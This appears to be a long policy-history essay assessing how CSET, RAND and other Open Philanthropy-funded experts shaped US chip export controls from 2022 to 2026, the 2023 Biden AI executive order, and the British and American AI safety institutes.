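Before anyone from CSET entered the White House, the government had already cut off a Chinese company's chip supply, restricted a Chinese factory and pressured the Dutch. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* says that key parts of the strategy began under Trump and that Biden greatly expanded them. McGuire also credits the Trump administration, telling The Wire China that it "demonstrated we had the regulatory tools". Chhabra thinks the actions against Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese telecoms firm, convinced China that relying on American technology was risky.

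Trump's officials, however, went after particular companies. Bown (2021), in *The Missing Chips*, describes their handling of a complicated supply chain as clumsy. Continuing this approach would have meant adding more names to the list. The 2022 rule did expand restrictions on 28 listed organisations, but it also restricted chips by their performance, for every buyer in China. Huawei's case explains how the government knew it could apply its rules to a factory in Taiwan, but not why it wanted to stop a Chinese internet company from buying Nvidia's chips.

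The Pentagon had its own reason for doing that. It was worried that China's military was catching up, and previous attempts to block only military buyers had failed. Allen points out that after the ban on Xeon processors, China's military supercomputer centres kept getting them through shell companies. Flynn had studied the same ban and concluded that controlling chips makes China build its own. Allen took it to show that controlling them for only some buyers doesn't work. A defence official who knew this history might well have arrived at a total ban without a think tank's help. Estevez, who had spent most of his career at the Pentagon, said at CNAS that letting an adversary use American technology "goes against the grain for me", and he presented the rule as part of his own review of policy towards China.

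Ambrose (2022), in *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus*, names Sullivan as an architect of the controls. In a speech on 16 September 2022, Sullivan said it was no longer enough to stay a couple of generations ahead of China in certain technologies and that America must "maintain as large of a lead as possible". According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022), Commerce officials used the same phrase when they explained the rule to the public.

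It is hard to separate Sullivan's influence from his staff's, though, because advisers usually have influence by persuading the person they work for. Buchanan recalled that Sullivan listened to the case and backed it. But if Sullivan, or whoever gave the order during the transition, had decided on equipment controls before the group arrived, he was choosing specialists to suit a policy. The order shows only that by January 2021 someone senior wanted the work done, and that person may have got the idea from CSET's papers. Something Sullivan wrote about chips before he met any of these people would help settle the question.

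### Comparing the papers with the rule

If CSET's staff had simply carried their published proposals into government, the rule should resemble the papers. In some ways it does not.

| Subject | CSET's papers | The October 2022 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-making equipment | Deny China the photolithography machines used for chips at 45 nanometres and below | Deny American equipment to Chinese-owned factories making processors at 16 or 14 nanometres and below |
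| AI chips for civilian buyers | Broadly allow sales | Presume denial for the most powerful chips |
| Allies | Act together with Japan and the Netherlands | Act first and keep negotiating |

The rule's equipment controls were narrower than those the papers proposed, but its chip controls were much broader. Under Khan's plan, China would eventually have struggled to make the 28-nanometre chips that Estevez was happy to leave alone.

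Some of the differences have simple explanations. The Dutch and Japanese had not yet agreed, so the United States could fully control only its own machines. Khan had suggested in an endnote that if the Netherlands stayed out, the United States and Japan could restrict the types of equipment they dominated. Estevez said that the 11 or so tools on the new list came only from American companies. This fairly closely matches Khan's fallback plan, although any official who looked up who made each tool would probably have had the same idea.

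The ban on AI chips is harder to trace to the papers. Flynn had objected to chip controls without equipment controls, and the rule imposed both, so it met his main condition. But CSET's later brief still supported letting Chinese companies buy chips for peaceful uses, and neither Khan's 2019 paper nor Flynn's proposed a performance limit. Buchanan's argument about compute is a more likely source. The rule limited how fast chips can exchange data, which fits a concern about large AI models because developers train them on many linked chips. But supercomputers for weapons research also need fast links, so the limit doesn't prove that Buchanan's argument influenced the rule.

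The group also dropped the old goal of keeping China about two generations behind, which the national security commission had recommended. The Carnegie Endowment explains that officials expected large numbers of older chips to match the computing power of new ones, so a two-generation gap would not hold China's AI back. Chhabra gave ChinaTalk a different reason, that the two-generation idea dates from after the Soviet collapse, when America had no great rival. The first reason depends on understanding how companies train AI models, which few people in government knew much about in 2021.

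All this suggests that the officials mattered more than the papers. Someone searching the rule for CSET's wording would miss most of the officials' influence and would find that they contradicted their former employer on chip sales. Dafoe had said that research is valuable mostly for what the researchers learn, and this case fits his view rather well.

### Which effects the record supports

The claim that these experts brought about the controls combines several claims, some with much better evidence than others.

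The United States would probably have acted against China's chip industry even without the experts. Trump had already begun to do so, the Pentagon was worried, and even the sceptical departments accepted that some controls were needed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that tighter equipment controls had an 80 per cent chance under Biden without the CSET group and a 90 per cent chance with it. Given that the controls were imposed, the chance that the group made the difference would be one in nine. A near-total ban on selling AI chips to China was far less expected. If the group raised the chance of a ban from 20 to 60 per cent, the chance that it made the difference would be two in three.

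The record better supports an effect on timing, mostly at the beginning. In early 2021 few senior officials were thinking about AI chips, and the experts already knew where the choke points were. Officials starting from nothing might have needed a year or more to learn this, although that is a guess. The experts had much less control over the end of the process. Other departments, foreign governments and Nvidia delayed the plan, and the H100 and China's reaction to Pelosi's visit helped to end the delay. Even so, the rule came out 54 days before ChatGPT's release. Without a plan ready in late 2021, officials would have had nothing to bring out when the Taiwan crisis came, as Kingdon's theory would predict.

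The evidence for the experts' influence is strongest on the design of the controls. Officials with different loyalties say Chhabra or his team worked out how to do it. Combining a performance limit, equipment controls and the foreign direct product rule required someone who understood both chips and export law. Without that expertise, a White House that wanted to be tough on China could have produced much cruder controls.

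The experts pushed for stricter controls against most other pressures. Buchanan called his view "maximalist". He wanted to apply the foreign direct product rule to chip-making equipment, which would have meant dictating to the Dutch and Japanese instead of negotiating with them. He also regretted not restricting advanced memory chips sooner and not choosing a better measure of chip performance in 2022, when Nvidia got around the limit by selling China slightly modified chips. Biden told his staff to "use a scalpel", and the Carnegie Endowment concludes that the internal debate and the lobbying made the rollout more cautious. The experts probably made the rule stricter than it would otherwise have been, but the rule was still weaker than they wanted.

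### Whether the funder created this expertise

Even if these officials made a large difference, Open Philanthropy can take credit only for the part of it that its funding caused. Several were well established before CSET existed. Matheny had run the intelligence community's research agency. Buchanan had been exploring AI since about 2014 and was already working on cyber operations. McGuire came from the State Department and did his research for a commission Congress had set up, so the grant contributed least to his role.

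Of the experts, Khan is the most likely to owe his influence to CSET. He published there on an obscure subject that turned out to be very important, then went to work on it at the NSC. Without the grant he might have done the same research elsewhere, but it is hard to think of another employer in 2019 that would have paid him to spend so long on it.

For most of the others, the funder seems to have gathered talent more than created it. That could still have been worth the money, because people who might otherwise have been scattered among universities and agencies spent up to two years in the same building, learned from one another about chips and AI, and then moved into government at the same time. Their timing was also lucky, because Biden's victory in November 2020 opened White House jobs to them less than two years after CSET began. If Trump had won, most of them would probably have stayed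 at Georgetown.

The controls are much weaker evidence for the parts of the strategy that trained newcomers. Nobody in this account took up a government career on 80,000 Hours' advice in 2019 and rose to a senior post. Open Philanthropy's first class of technology fellows started their placements in 2022, after the White House had settled its approach.

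## Did the export controls last, and did they serve the strategy's aims?

Open Philanthropy wanted to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe, so the October 2022 export controls served its strategy only if they reduced that risk. People from CSET may have designed the controls well and still achieved little, if later governments abandoned them or Chinese companies got around them. The controls could also have worked as intended and made the world more dangerous.

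### The gaps that officials closed in 2023 and 2024

The first rule exempted even powerful chips if they exchanged data with other chips at less than 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia responded with two chips for the Chinese market, the A800 and the H800, which exchanged data at 400 and 300 gigabytes a second. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, a history of the controls up to 2024, finds that the rule's drafters underestimated how much a developer could do with large numbers of weaker chips and relied on a limit that manufacturers could easily stay under.

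In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the limit on data exchange and began to restrict chips with as little as a third of the computing power in the original threshold. It also added a test of performance density (computing power divided by chip area), which covered small, efficient chips that a buyer could link together in large numbers. BIS extended its restrictions to 43 more countries, because Chinese companies had been able to buy chips through subsidiaries abroad. Raimondo, who had leaned towards the doubters in 2022, now said that if a company redesigned a chip around a limit, "I'm going to control it the very next day", although BIS had taken a year to do so this time.

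Chinese developers benefited greatly from that year. According to Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, DeepSeek has said it used 2,048 H800s for a model released in December 2024, and Moonshot AI has said it used H800s for one released in January 2026. The mistake was therefore probably still helping Chinese developers more than two years after BIS corrected it. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that he would have used the density measure from the start.

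The controls on chip-making equipment had similar problems. In September 2023 Huawei's new phone turned out to contain a 7-nanometre processor from SMIC, far more advanced than the rule was meant to allow. SMIC had made it with older photolithography machines, building up each fine pattern from several coarser exposures. American equipment makers could also legally supply advanced Chinese factories from plants outside the United States, as long as no Americans took part. In one case CSIS describes, an overhead track carried silicon wafers between an advanced SMIC factory and an older one next to it, so the two worked as a single factory.

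In December 2024 BIS applied the foreign direct product rule to chip-making equipment and put 140 more companies on the Entity List. It also banned sales to China of high-bandwidth memory, which sits in stacks close to the processor and supplies data fast enough to keep it busy. Huawei's best AI processors depended on Samsung's high-bandwidth memory.

Buchanan wished the government had done both things sooner. His interviewer, Jordan Schneider, mentioned a chart showing that exports of chip-making equipment had doubled after the controls began, and Buchanan did not dispute it. Some of those purchases may have been stockpiling. Even so, the equipment controls that Flynn had made a condition of a chip ban may have existed only on paper for the rule's first two years.

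### What the Trump administration changed

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, and formally withdrew it in November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). In April 2025, the Trump administration also blocked sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the controls, but it agreed to allow them in July.

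The H200 was a much bigger concession. It has about the same maximum computing power as the H100, the chip that officials had hurried to keep out of China in 2022. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers, and in January BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), exports to China could not exceed half of what Nvidia sold for use in the United States, an independent laboratory had to test the chips, and the government charged a 25 per cent tariff on chips that passed through the United States on their way to China.

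Buchanan had told ChinaTalk in late 2025 that the policy had "stuck" and that lobbying had been unable to overcome a growing consensus behind it in both parties. The H200 decision followed months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, so Buchanan was at least partly wrong.

Yet in July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). By then China's government was a larger obstacle than America's, because it wanted companies to buy Chinese processors. It allowed the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August. The US had licensed each company to buy up to about 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case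 import licenses* (James, 2026).

Sales then rose. Nvidia reported selling China $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips in the quarter ending 25 October. Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. These figures are hard to reconcile, since $2.4 billion divided by 600,000 is only $4,000 a chip, far below the likely price. Either Nvidia sold most of those chips in other quarters or one of the numbers is wrong. On 17 November Nvidia said, without explaining why, that it had stopped shipping these products to China, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Huang had left his post the week before.

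How strict a licensing system is depends on the people who run it. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who said Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. If they are right, good technical staff at BIS would have made little difference.

### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

The controls had left another gap from the beginning, because a Chinese company that could not buy the best chips could rent time on them in another country. In October 2023, BIS banned the export of these chips to a third country "for an entity" based in China, but it did not expressly say that the ban covered renting. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of AI chips, and data centres there sold computing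 power to Chinese customers.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for this business when it exceeds the equivalent of about 750 H100s, counted across all linked data centres. That limit would have covered a rented cluster like the one DeepSeek used for its 2024 model. Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil and the four Southeast Asian countries, unless the buyer is an American company. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit can continue for 90 days, until mid-February 2027, while they get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

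The rule may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS previously advised that selling computing power as a service was outside its rules, and supported a bill to give it more authority. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule banned the practice all along.

| Gap in the October 2022 rule | What companies did | When BIS acted | Delay |
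|---|---|---|---|
| Chips with slower links to other chips | Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 | October 2023 | 12 months |
| High-bandwidth memory | Huawei used Samsung's | December 2024 | 26 months |
| Equipment made outside the United States | American firms could supply Chinese factories from abroad | December 2024 | 26 months |
| Rented computing power | Chinese firms used data centres in Southeast Asia | November 2026 | 49 months |

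At the start of December 2026, the US government still banned sales to China of Nvidia's two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Rubin. Chinese firms could legally buy the older H200, but Nvidia was not shipping it. The central part of the 2022 policy had therefore lasted four years and a change of party in the White House, although at times with large exceptions.

Responsibility for the controls had also shifted. In an unusual press release, BIS (2026) described the November rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. In 2022 the Treasury had been among the departments that wanted weaker controls. The new rule suggests that much of the demand for controls never depended on CSET's former staff, who had left the White House nearly two years earlier. If so, the controls are more likely to last, but their first designers can claim less credit.

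### How much the controls held China back

The best recent evidence on Chinese access to chips comes from analyzing trained models. Developers begin training by filling a model with random numbers, which depend partly on the design of the chip that generates them. Traces of these numbers remain in the finished model. Unemployment Labs recovered these traces from published models and searched for the hardware that would reproduce them. It tested the method on 24 models whose developers had named their chips and got all 24 right.

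It found signs of Blackwell chips in six models that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group had released since April 2026. It estimates that each training run needed roughly 500 to 3,000 of the chips for two or three months. The method identifies the type of chip on which a developer started the model, and the developer probably used the same chips for the rest of the training. The method can't show where the chips were or whether anyone broke the law. A company could have rented them in Malaysia, which was at least arguably legal before November 2026, or smuggled them into China.

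Smuggling happened. CSIS cites investigations that found single orders worth more than $100 million, some for entire servers. Buchanan said the best argument against the controls was that the government could not enforce them because BIS never had enough money, and that he never heard an opponent make this argument. He rejected its conclusion but said he would have strengthened enforcement.

The same study also contains evidence that the controls had some effect. The newest models it could analyze from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun were all developed on Hopper chips, the generation before Blackwell. Their developers may have been unable to get Blackwells or may not have needed them. When BIS restricted rented chips in November, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China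 as pressure mounts*. He had an interest in complaining, though executives usually prefer to tell investors that they can cope.

Chinese-made chips are harder to assess. In 2023, SMIC's 7-nanometre processor proved that China could make fairly advanced chips, but not how many or at what cost. James concluded in August 2026 that homemade chips had already taken over the Chinese market. If so, they do not yet seem to have taken over the training of leading models. Of the ten Chinese developers whose latest models Unemployment Labs discusses, nine left signs of Nvidia chips. The exception, Meituan, says it trained its model entirely on specialised AI chips, and the model carries no trace of Nvidia's. Chinese chips may be much more common in running finished models, which this method does not detect.

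Estimates of the gap between the best American and Chinese models vary widely. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index. It found that American companies had developed every leading model since 2023 and that Chinese models were four to 14 months behind, with an average of seven. The latest model in the comparison dates from December 2025. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index concludes that the gap "has effectively closed". It puts the American lead at 2.7 per cent in March 2026, according to Business Today (2026), and reports that the two countries have traded the lead several times since early 2025.

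The two groups rely on different measures, and a small difference in scores can still take months to make up. Estimates in months also depend on the method, because developers release models at irregular intervals and a Chinese model will rarely have exactly the same score as an earlier American one. The blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that an analyst must compare the Chinese model with the nearest American model above or below it in score, or fit a smooth curve to each country's results.

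Neither estimate measures how much of the gap the controls caused. Epoch AI's comparison begins in 2023, after the controls began, so it doesn't cover any earlier period. American private investment in AI was about 23 times China's, at $285.9 billion against $12.4 billion, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). These figures leave out government money, but with such a large difference, China might well have trailed even if it could have bought any chip it wanted.

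Stanford's figures show that the gap between American and Chinese models has shrunk since May 2023, when American leads on its tests ranged from 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points. If the controls had worked as intended, the gap should have grown as Chinese developers fell further behind on chips. Supporters can reply that the controls leaked, and that China would have caught up completely without them. That is possible, but it would mean the controls have so far preserved a lead of some months rather than created a large one.

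### A lead with no fixed size

Open Philanthropy had agreed with Danzig that superiority over rivals is not the same as security. But the policy its grantees helped write replaced the goal of staying about two generations ahead with the goal of getting as far ahead as possible.

Suppose, for illustration, that each generation of chips is twice as powerful as the last. A rival country that is always allowed to import chips two generations behind the best gets chips a quarter as powerful, and it improves on a predictable schedule. If the legal limit instead stays fixed at that level while American chips improve, the rival's imports are an eighth as powerful as the best after one more generation and a sixteenth after two. It keeps falling further behind unless it can make its own chips.

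Officials did not follow the new goal consistently. CSIS says the 2024 memory controls aimed to keep China at least two generations behind. The H200 is two generations older than Rubin, so Trump's decision to allow its sale came close to restoring the old policy, whether or not he intended that. Biden's officials had dropped that policy because they worried that China could make up for older chips by using more of them, and Trump's limit on the number of exports partly addresses that worry.

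### Whether a lead makes AI safer

Someone worried about catastrophe could support the controls because a lead gives American developers time to test their models. If the best Chinese developer is seven months behind, American developers could together spend almost seven months testing a dangerous model and still release it first. A government that expected to lose the lead within weeks would find it much harder to ask them to wait.

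American companies would have to wait together, because they also compete with one another. A company that waits alone may lose customers to an American rival, however far behind China is, and export controls don't change that. A lead over China improves safety only if companies use it to wait, whether because of a law, an agreement or their own caution. The value of the controls therefore depends partly on the kind of domestic rules that the strategy's backers had been reluctant to lobby for.

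Buchanan told ChinaTalk that even on the best defence of the policy, a lead in computing power only gives America time, and "if we don't use that time, we get zero points". He was talking mainly about getting AI into the armed forces and intelligence agencies before other countries did. He compared America to Britain and France, which invented the tank but used it less well than Germany. The interview was about national security, so the remark doesn't show that he thought accidents unimportant. Still, a government could follow his advice completely by putting AI into weapons faster, and Danzig had warned that this would create systems nobody could control.

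Critics such as Jacobin think the controls intensified a race. A rival that expects to fall further behind each year has a strong reason to build its own chip industry and little reason to agree to limits on AI. Its developers may also use their scarce chips for training rather than safety tests. China retaliated by restricting critical minerals and investigating an old Nvidia acquisition. On 17 November 2026, its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over the new rule, according to *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) in Global Times, a state newspaper.

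Trade retaliation, however, is not evidence that Chinese developers became more reckless. A week after that threat, China extended its suspension of export curbs on several minerals until late January. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen that month and promised more cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. They may not keep the promise, but the controls evidently did not stop the two governments from talking. China had announced before the 2022 rule that it aimed to lead the world in AI, so the controls did not start the race, even if they made it worse.

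The 90-day deadline for data centres could help test whether the controls slow China down. If enforcement is serious, developers that relied on rented Blackwells should fall behind other developers after February 2027, and traces in their new models should show which chips they switched to. If nothing changes, the controls probably let too much through to delay China by much.

To show that the controls intensified an AI race, critics would need Chinese documents or testimony linking the controls to weaker safety testing, faster military use of AI or the rejection of an agreement. Higher Chinese spending on chips would not be enough, because a country can want its own chip industry for many other reasons.

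Supporters of the controls would need an example of an American company or the government delaying something dangerous because China was far enough behind. Minutes of a meeting where a company discussed the size of the lead and decided to postpone a release would be strong evidence. If companies release models just as quickly with a 14-month lead as with a four-month lead, they are not using the extra time for safety.

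## What trained officials delivered when AI reached the political agenda in 2023

At best, the chip controls gave companies and governments time to act more carefully. Few politicians thought about how to use that time until spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, in March, and the following week the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a pause. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

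Supporters of capacity-building had prepared for AI to reach the political agenda. When it did in 2023, some of the people they had funded worked in the White House or advised it, and others were fellows in Senate offices. The White House and the British government acted on AI before the end of the year. Congress held many meetings but did not pass a general AI safety law.

### The reporting duty in Biden's order

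President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2, the part closest to the strategy's concerns, directed the Commerce Secretary to collect reports from any company developing or intending to develop a "dual-use foundation model", roughly a general-purpose model capable enough to threaten national security (Federal Register, 2023).

Companies had to describe their training plans and how they protected the training from attackers. They had to say who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how they guarded them. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. Until NIST, the government's standards agency, issued guidance on testing, companies had to include any results they already had on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and a model's ability to copy itself.

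An official can't tell how dangerous a model will be before it is trained, but a company knows roughly how much computing power it plans to use. The order therefore applied the duty to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences, such as DNA. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations a second also had to report each cluster's location and computing power. Reaching that threshold would take about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

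The thresholds for clusters and models fit together quite well. A cluster at the threshold, running at its maximum, would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or just under 12 days. If training used only 40 per cent of the maximum, it would take 29 days. Anyone who could train a covered model within a month would therefore own or rent computers that the government already knew about. The biological threshold was a thousand times lower, so much smaller projects had to report. The same cluster could reach it in under an hour.

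The numbers were provisional, and the order required the Commerce Secretary to set new ones and keep updating them. This was sensible because developers keep finding ways to get better models from the same computing power. But the section only required companies to report information. It gave the government no power to delay or prevent a release, even if the reported results were alarming.

Biden could impose the reporting duty without Congress because the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, gives presidents wide powers over industry for national defence. Raul and Mushka's *The US Plans to Lead the Way on Global AI Policy* cites a White House announcement that agencies had met every 90-day deadline and that developers of the most powerful systems already had to report. Nine agencies had also assessed the risks of AI in critical infrastructure.

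### Who supplied the ideas

*The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order* describes how Bruce Reed led the work on the order. Reed had been a Democratic policy adviser for decades and was not an AI specialist. The article traces the White House's approach partly to a belief, which Reed shared with Biden, that large technology companies had become arrogant. Much of the political will therefore came from people who didn't need a think tank to make them wary of Silicon Valley.

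Buchanan was the most obvious specialist from the network. Documents the Washington Examiner obtained show that Matheny brought him from CSET into the White House under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. Georgetown kept paying his salary, and the government reimbursed the university each month. Buchanan later became the White House's special adviser on AI. He told the Examiner that he had followed all the ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff.

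Matheny left the White House in June 2022 and took over RAND. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million in 2023 for its work on risks from advanced AI. In September 2024 Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny demanding an account of RAND's part in the 2023 executive order on AI. He cited a Politico report that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had been particularly involved in section 4. A RAND spokesperson had described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. RAND also told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, which could be true even if his staff drafted parts of it.

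Cruz added that the order contained all six recommendations from Jeff Alstott's *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (2023). Alstott, a senior RAND scientist, had presented this testimony to a Senate subcommittee 41 days before Biden signed the order. The testimony may not explain the match, because the White House had been working on the order since at least July. If RAND was helping with the drafts, Alstott may have been recommending what he already knew the White House planned. Others had also published similar ideas. In July 2023, Markus Anderljung of GovAI and a large group of co-authors proposed that developers of the most capable models register with the government and report on their work.

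The drafts would be much better evidence than the testimony. If a RAND draft contained the threshold of 10^26 operations before any White House document did, that would be close to conclusive. Even without the drafts, Politico's report and RAND's partial admission make it likely that the network shaped section 4. Cruz was hostile to RAND and spent much of his letter accusing it of helping to censor social media, but RAND did not deny helping with the executive order.

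Biden would very probably have signed some order on AI without these people, because the public was alarmed and his staff already distrusted the industry. But few career politicians would have quickly thought of a reporting duty triggered by computing power, which resembles what Buchanan had been arguing since 2020. As with the chip controls, the experts' influence is easier to see in the design of the policy than in the decision to adopt one.

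### The hiring drive

Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the administration hired "probably more than a thousand people" in 2023 and 2024 to improve the government's ability to deal with AI. He had made this a priority once he worked with the president's chief of staff. If the figure is about right, the administration hired roughly ten times as many people in those two years as Horizon has placed since 2022. This is a good argument that one well-placed official can achieve more than a fellowship programme, although Horizon's fellows cost the taxpayer less.

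The figure is rough and comes from the man who ran the effort, who did not say what the new employees worked on. Biden's order gave agencies so many tasks that a large share probably had nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

Many of the new staff were also easy to dismiss because new federal employees normally serve a trial period. In early 2025, the Trump administration dismissed thousands of people who were still in theirs. Buchanan said that the intelligence agencies had since lost some of the people who best understood AI. He called Vinh Nguyen, the chief AI officer at the National Security Agency (NSA), one of the best civil servants he had worked with, and blamed the activist Laura Loomer for Nguyen's dismissal.

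### The repeal

The order's main weakness was that a new president could overturn it. RAND's own researchers warned of this in an April 2024 paper, which Cruz quotes, and suggested that Congress consider "more permanent legislative approaches". That summer the Republican platform promised to overturn the order. The platform called it "dangerous" and full of "radical left-wing ideas", as quoted in The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026). Fortune (2025) reported that Trump repealed the order within hours of returning to office.

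Better drafting would probably not have saved the order, since Trump revoked many of Biden's other orders the same day. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finalized it. A final rule would have taken longer to withdraw, but the administration could have declined to enforce it in the meantime, as it later did with the AI Diffusion Rule.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that an order Trump signed in June 2026 contains tasks similar to those in Biden's. Trump's order asks agencies to create a framework under which developers can give the government access to an advanced model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. In one respect this goes further than Biden's order, under which companies reported their own test results without giving the government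 access to the model. But companies can refuse to take part, and the order expressly rules out compulsory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Officials finished the framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that they had not released it.

The Trump administration began by rejecting the 2023 group's work but later wanted some of the same information. That isn't proof that the group had a lasting influence, since Trump's advisers could have thought of early testing themselves, particularly after the AI incidents of 2026.

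### Britain's taskforce and institute

Britain started by creating a taskforce on foundation models, for which the government announced £100 million in April 2023. In June the government chose as chair Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had recently written in the Financial Times that companies should slow the race to "God-like AI". The taskforce hired researchers from AI companies and universities so that the government could test models itself instead of relying on the developers' word.

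Prime Minister Rishi Sunak then hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The United States, China and more than two dozen other governments signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. Leading companies agreed to let governments test their models, and the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute.

The strategy's academic centres contributed more here than to the first American fellowships. Jade Leung had worked at GovAI and then at OpenAI before she became the institute's chief technology officer. GovAI's researchers had spent years on questions that few British civil servants had considered. But Sunak's wish for Britain to lead on AI mattered at least as much. The same people would probably have kept writing papers if the prime minister had not wanted a summit and a budget to match.

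After Labour won the July 2024 election, the new government kept the institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In November 2026 the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* put the American counterpart's budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's. The American centre gets $10 million a year, so the British institute must have about $80 million. That is enough to keep a large technical staff, which an adviser to one minister could not have done. The institute still depends on developers' cooperation, because Parliament has not given it the power to demand a model or stop its release.

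### The American institute and its successor

The Biden administration announced its own AI Safety Institute at the time of the Bletchley summit and put it inside NIST. Paul Christiano, who had founded a nonprofit that tested whether AI models could act dangerously on their own, became the institute's head of AI safety in 2024. A consortium of companies, universities and other groups began work alongside the institute and grew to about 280 members, but FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* found no public record of its meetings or achievements.

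The institute outlasted the order, but in 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to focus on national security and American competitiveness. In May 2026 CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with safeguards reduced or removed, which let it test what the models could do for someone who bypassed those safeguards.

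A supporter of capacity-building could fairly call this a success. The administration disliked the word "safety" but kept the office, and the companies kept sending it models. But the centre's leadership has been unstable since then. According to the Associated Press, the administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026) reports that Raman, who runs the centre's parent office, took over temporarily. He was still in charge in November.

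By then the centre had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It had also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. In October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the staff had since begun reporting there informally. Critics fear that political appointees will soften or hide the centre's findings. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more money and attention.

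A secret test result can help an official decide whether to restrict a model, but nobody outside can check whether the official ignored it. With its present budget of $10 million a year, the centre would also find it hard to resist pressure. That is slightly less than CSET received annually from Open Philanthropy's first grant, and CSET doesn't have to test anyone's models.

### Why advice did not produce a law

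Congress had plenty of expert advice. Matheny (2023) testified to a Senate committee on 8 March, before GPT-4 came out. The three witnesses at a September Senate hearing were Alstott, Gregory Allen of CSIS and Dewey Murdick, then the head of CSET (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-136*, 2023). That autumn, Chuck Schumer held a series of closed forums with executives, researchers and campaigners. His main Senate allies on AI had fellows on their staff. The House later set up a bipartisan task force of 24 members.

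The forums led to a Senate "roadmap" in May 2024, which left the detailed work to the committees. The House task force published a long report that December. Neither chamber passed a general AI safety bill before the session ended.

A senator's adviser can improve a bill but can't bring it to the floor for a vote. 80,000 Hours explains that even bills with majority support can stall for months or years if party leaders have other priorities. Stand-alone bills rarely pass, so most changes have to be added to legislation that Congress must approve anyway, such as the annual defence bill, and opponents get several chances to remove them. In 2023 and 2024 Republicans controlled the House and Democrats controlled the Senate, so a safety law also needed support from leaders of both parties.

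Members of Congress also disagreed about the problem. Some wanted licences for advanced models, others cared more about discrimination or jobs, and many feared that any rules would help China. More expertise could have clarified these choices, but senators would still have had to decide which mattered most. Biden could settle the same disagreements by taking advice from Reed and signing an order. His order may have made a law seem less urgent.

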